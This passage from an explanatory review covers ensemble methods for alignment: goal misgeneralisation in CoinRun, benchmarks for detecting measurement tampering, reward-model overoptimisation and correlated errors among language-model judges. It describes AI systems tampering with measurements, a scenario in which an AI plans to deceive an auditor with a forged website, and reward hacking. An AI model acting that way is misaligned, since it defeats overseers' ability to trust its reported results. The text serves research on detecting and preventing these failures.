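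The method gave no improvement over ordinary ensembles on larger image classifiers. One likely reason is that two directions can be at right angles and still carry the same information, which is also a weakness of the gradient penalty. A different loss, which penalises networks for treating the same pairs of images as similar, worked better than ordinary ensembles. The test trained a new linear classifier on the networks' features for a related task, so it measured whether the features were useful but not whether the networks' own predictions avoided a shortcut.

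In language modelling, no version of the similarity loss beat an ordinary ensemble on text from a different distribution. Three other ways to encourage diversity, including penalties on similar predictions and extra weight for tokens the ensemble predicted badly, made no significant difference either.

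## Ensembles for reward models and AI oversight

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers study shortcuts because a system can learn a goal, or a standard for judging other systems' work, that matches the intended one only in training.

### Goals that match only in training

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was the only source of reward and always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents often missed it and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents could still play the game well but used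 that ability to reach the wrong place.

Collecting the coin and reaching the right end earn the same reward on every training level, so the two goals are perfectly correlated. Adding levels that break this correlation helps, as similar exceptions do for image classifiers. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent failed less often when they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. But designers will add such levels only if they have noticed that the training levels are ambiguous.

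Stuart Armstrong, one of the inventors of ACE, proposed a more general approach. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes "model splintering", in which the features or concepts that a system uses shift as the world changes. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that these changes lie on a continuum, from a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the basic categories, where it may be unclear what to do.

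Franklin and colleagues argue that alignment requires concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept or goal from the context that defined it to a more general one. An AI system that learns its goal from videos of happy people could extend that goal to making people happy or to producing more such videos, since the training data fit both. ACE's two heads are meant to find such alternatives.

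*CoinRun* (2023) applied ACE to the game. The ACE agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, then continued to learn on the test levels without any information about reward. The paper reports that it generalised to the correct goal. The test levels served as unlabelled target data, so the agent had already seen levels where the coin was not at the right end.

### Detecting tampered measurements

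An AI system that earns reward for good measurements can either do its task or interfere with the measurements. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built data sets for detecting this interference. Each has a trusted set, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where they may be wrong. When every measurement looks good, the example is a real positive if the outcome is also good and a fake positive if the outcome is bad. The detector has to tell these apart without outcome labels for the untrusted set, and Roger and colleagues score it by its AUC.

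In the "Diamond in a Vault" data set, each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that contains a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the right shine and description.

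The "Generated Stories" data set contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to reach a profit target. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor, for example with a forged website.

On the trusted set, "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements look good" are always both true or both false. Because this spurious correlation is complete, a detector that relies on the measurements will accept every fake positive. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, explains that an AI that tampers successfully has information its overseer lacks, and that a reliable way to extract that information could help train AIs not to tamper.

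Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on these two data sets, using the language models CodeGen-350M for the vault programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. Both methods used the trusted examples as labelled source data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data, ignoring the measurements on the untrusted examples.

ACE normally trains its heads to disagree in two ways. Only one is possible here, because the AI tampers only to make a bad outcome look good. Daniels and colleagues therefore kept only the part of the loss for cases where the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. This also shows which head to use, because the head for the true outcome predicts "bad" when the two disagree.

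They compared both methods with two simple baselines: a classifier trained on the trusted set, and a model that predicts whether all the measurements will look good. On average over eight runs, ACE and DivDis beat these baselines, and ACE beat DivDis, especially on the stories. Neither matched the best existing detector, which had an AUC of 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories, though ACE came within one point of it on the vault programs.

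The best detector is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features to separate examples with contradictory measurements from trusted examples. Contradictory measurements are probably the result of a failed attempt to tamper, as when a vault's description mentions a diamond but nothing in the vault is hard enough to be one. The classifier is then used to flag successful tampering, so this method requires failed attempts in the training data. About 15% of the untrusted training examples in the vault data set have contradictory measurements.

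Daniels and colleagues suggest that ACE could help against an AI that never leaves traces of a failed attempt, because ACE does not use contradictions, but they did not test this. They report no ACE results for the original benchmark's two other data sets, which lack strong evidence of failed tampering. The test also suited ACE's settings, since the lower bound on disagreement was 0.1 and about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake positives. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the heads may disagree because untrusted examples are harder than trusted ones, rather than because of tampering.

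Detectors can do much worse on cases unlike their training data. A 2026 experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog elicited lies from language models in 12 settings and trained the same models to detect them. Their AUC was 0.95 on familiar types of lie and about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones.

### Reward models

A reward model scores the answers of a language model. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one. The probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ is modelled as

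σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁))

where r is the score and σ converts the difference into a probability. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. If people preferred slightly longer answers, length can become a shortcut for quality, and training can push the language model towards answers much longer than any that people compared. The reward model's own errors thus help to cause the distribution shift that exposes them. When the score keeps rising while true quality stops improving or falls, researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation.

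Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles almost always helped. They measured "true" quality with another reward model because human judgement would have cost more. In best-of-n selection, where a language model generates n answers and the reward models pick one, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the ensemble's lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Averaging the scores led to overoptimisation when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to prevent overoptimisation completely.

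Later work reduced the computing resources these ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one reward model with three heads gave a similar benefit to three separate models. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensemble members that each had their own small trainable additions to a shared network resisted reward hacking better than separate heads, which share every other layer and so have little room to differ.

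*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less favorable conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, combining five random seeds for pretraining with five for fine-tuning. The models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, so the human comparisons had left the reward model underspecified.

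Diversity from pretraining helped more than diversity from fine-tuning. In one test, the reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model compared each selected summary with an ordinary output of the language model that wrote it. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining seed.

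Even in the more diverse ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists. The reward models favored lists even though the labels gave no obvious reason to, since lists appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Training for overall quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy shortened them and led the language model to leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers so far from the human data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

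Using models from different developers does not necessarily prevent this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model was trained on school mathematics problems, and its reward was averaged over four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward continued to rise.

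### Shared errors that disagreement cannot reveal

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training on a substitute reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the original model's answers. Averaging several reward models brings the substitute closer to the true reward only to the extent that their errors cancel out.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each evaluator's error into a part that all the evaluators share and a part that differs between them. As in any ensemble, averaging does not remove the shared part, which also has no effect on how much the evaluators disagree. Suppose three evaluators all give a padded answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may overrate it by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the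 scores alone can distinguish them. A penalty for disagreement would not lower this answer's score, because the evaluators agree.

Selecting from more answers makes the remaining error worse. If the averaged error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the selected answer's expected overrating from this error is at most

√(2v ln K)

where K is the number of answers. For one evaluator with a variance of 1, the limit at 32 answers is 2.63. For four evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.625 and the limit falls to 2.08. But it returns to 2.63 at 256 answers, so a longer search can cancel out the benefit of the ensemble.

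In a test with real evaluators, five of them scored 32 answers to each mathematics problem. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. The result was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for a single evaluator, and no more complicated way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. The size of the gain may not hold for stronger language models, because the one that wrote the answers was very small and only 3% of its answers were correct.

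### How correlated language models' errors are

Correlation limits the benefit of adding reward models. Suppose m models have the same error variance σ², and any two have an error correlation of η. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) shows that the ensemble's accuracy is then

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, a single model is right 84% of the time. Nine independent models would be right 99.9% of the time, but nine with a correlation of 0.39 reach only 93%, and no number of them can exceed 94.5%.

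*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, or which of two explanations fits a story better. The number of effective votes is m/(1 + η(m − 1)), where m is the number of judges and η is their correlation, which is 2.18 here. The table compares their majority vote with the best single judge and with a simulation of independent judges that make similar errors.

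| Data set | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge | Shortfall from independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 points |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 points |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 points |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. About half of these shared mistakes were wrong answers of "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the correct labels were contradictions. A shared shortcut, such as relying on negation words, could produce this pattern. The judges could also have a different standard for contradiction from the 100 people whose majority view set the correct label, and who often disagreed with each other. But the judges also had only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, which tests choosing the better of two answers and is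 closer to a reward model's task.

Models can all fail on the same problems even when the correlation between pairs of them is low. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the pairwise correlations. Voting, or any other method that selects one of the models' answers, cannot get those problems right.

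*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. Some of this correlation may not reflect shared mistakes, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

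Choosing models from different developers reduces the correlation only a little. On a mixture of tasks, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within families of models and 0.46 between families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models with the same developer or base architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, so better models may be less independent judges. Diversity still has some value, since when Chen compared ensembles of equal quality, one with weakly correlated errors beat one that combined repeated answers from a single model.

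### How far results from image classifiers carry over

Reward models and language-model judges share errors much as image classifiers share shortcuts, and studies have found this in recent models from many developers. There is much less evidence that training them to disagree would help. The models in these studies differed in random seed, pretraining or developer, but no loss term encouraged them to disagree. ACE and DivDis used such a term to detect tampering, but only on artificial data and with networks of up to about a billion parameters. In language modelling, penalties on similar predictions failed to improve on ordinary ensembles.

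Human preference data differs from the benchmarks on which DivDis did best, where one shortcut matched every training label. In the summary data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and people also slightly preferred summaries that copied more of the original text. When several weak shortcuts are available, two reward models can disagree even though both rely on shortcuts.

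A classifier's target images also stay the same regardless of what it learns, but a language model in training keeps shifting towards answers that its reward models overrate. Reward models that disagree about its earlier answers may therefore agree about its later ones. Developers could repeat the disagreement training on new answers, since the language model can generate many unlabeled ones.

Developers who train an ensemble of reward models would still have to decide which one is right. This was easy for measurement tampering, because tampering only hides bad outcomes. But when two reward models disagree about a long answer, the extra length may be padding or useful detail. Someone has to read the answer to find out, and developers use reward models largely to avoid having people judge every answer.
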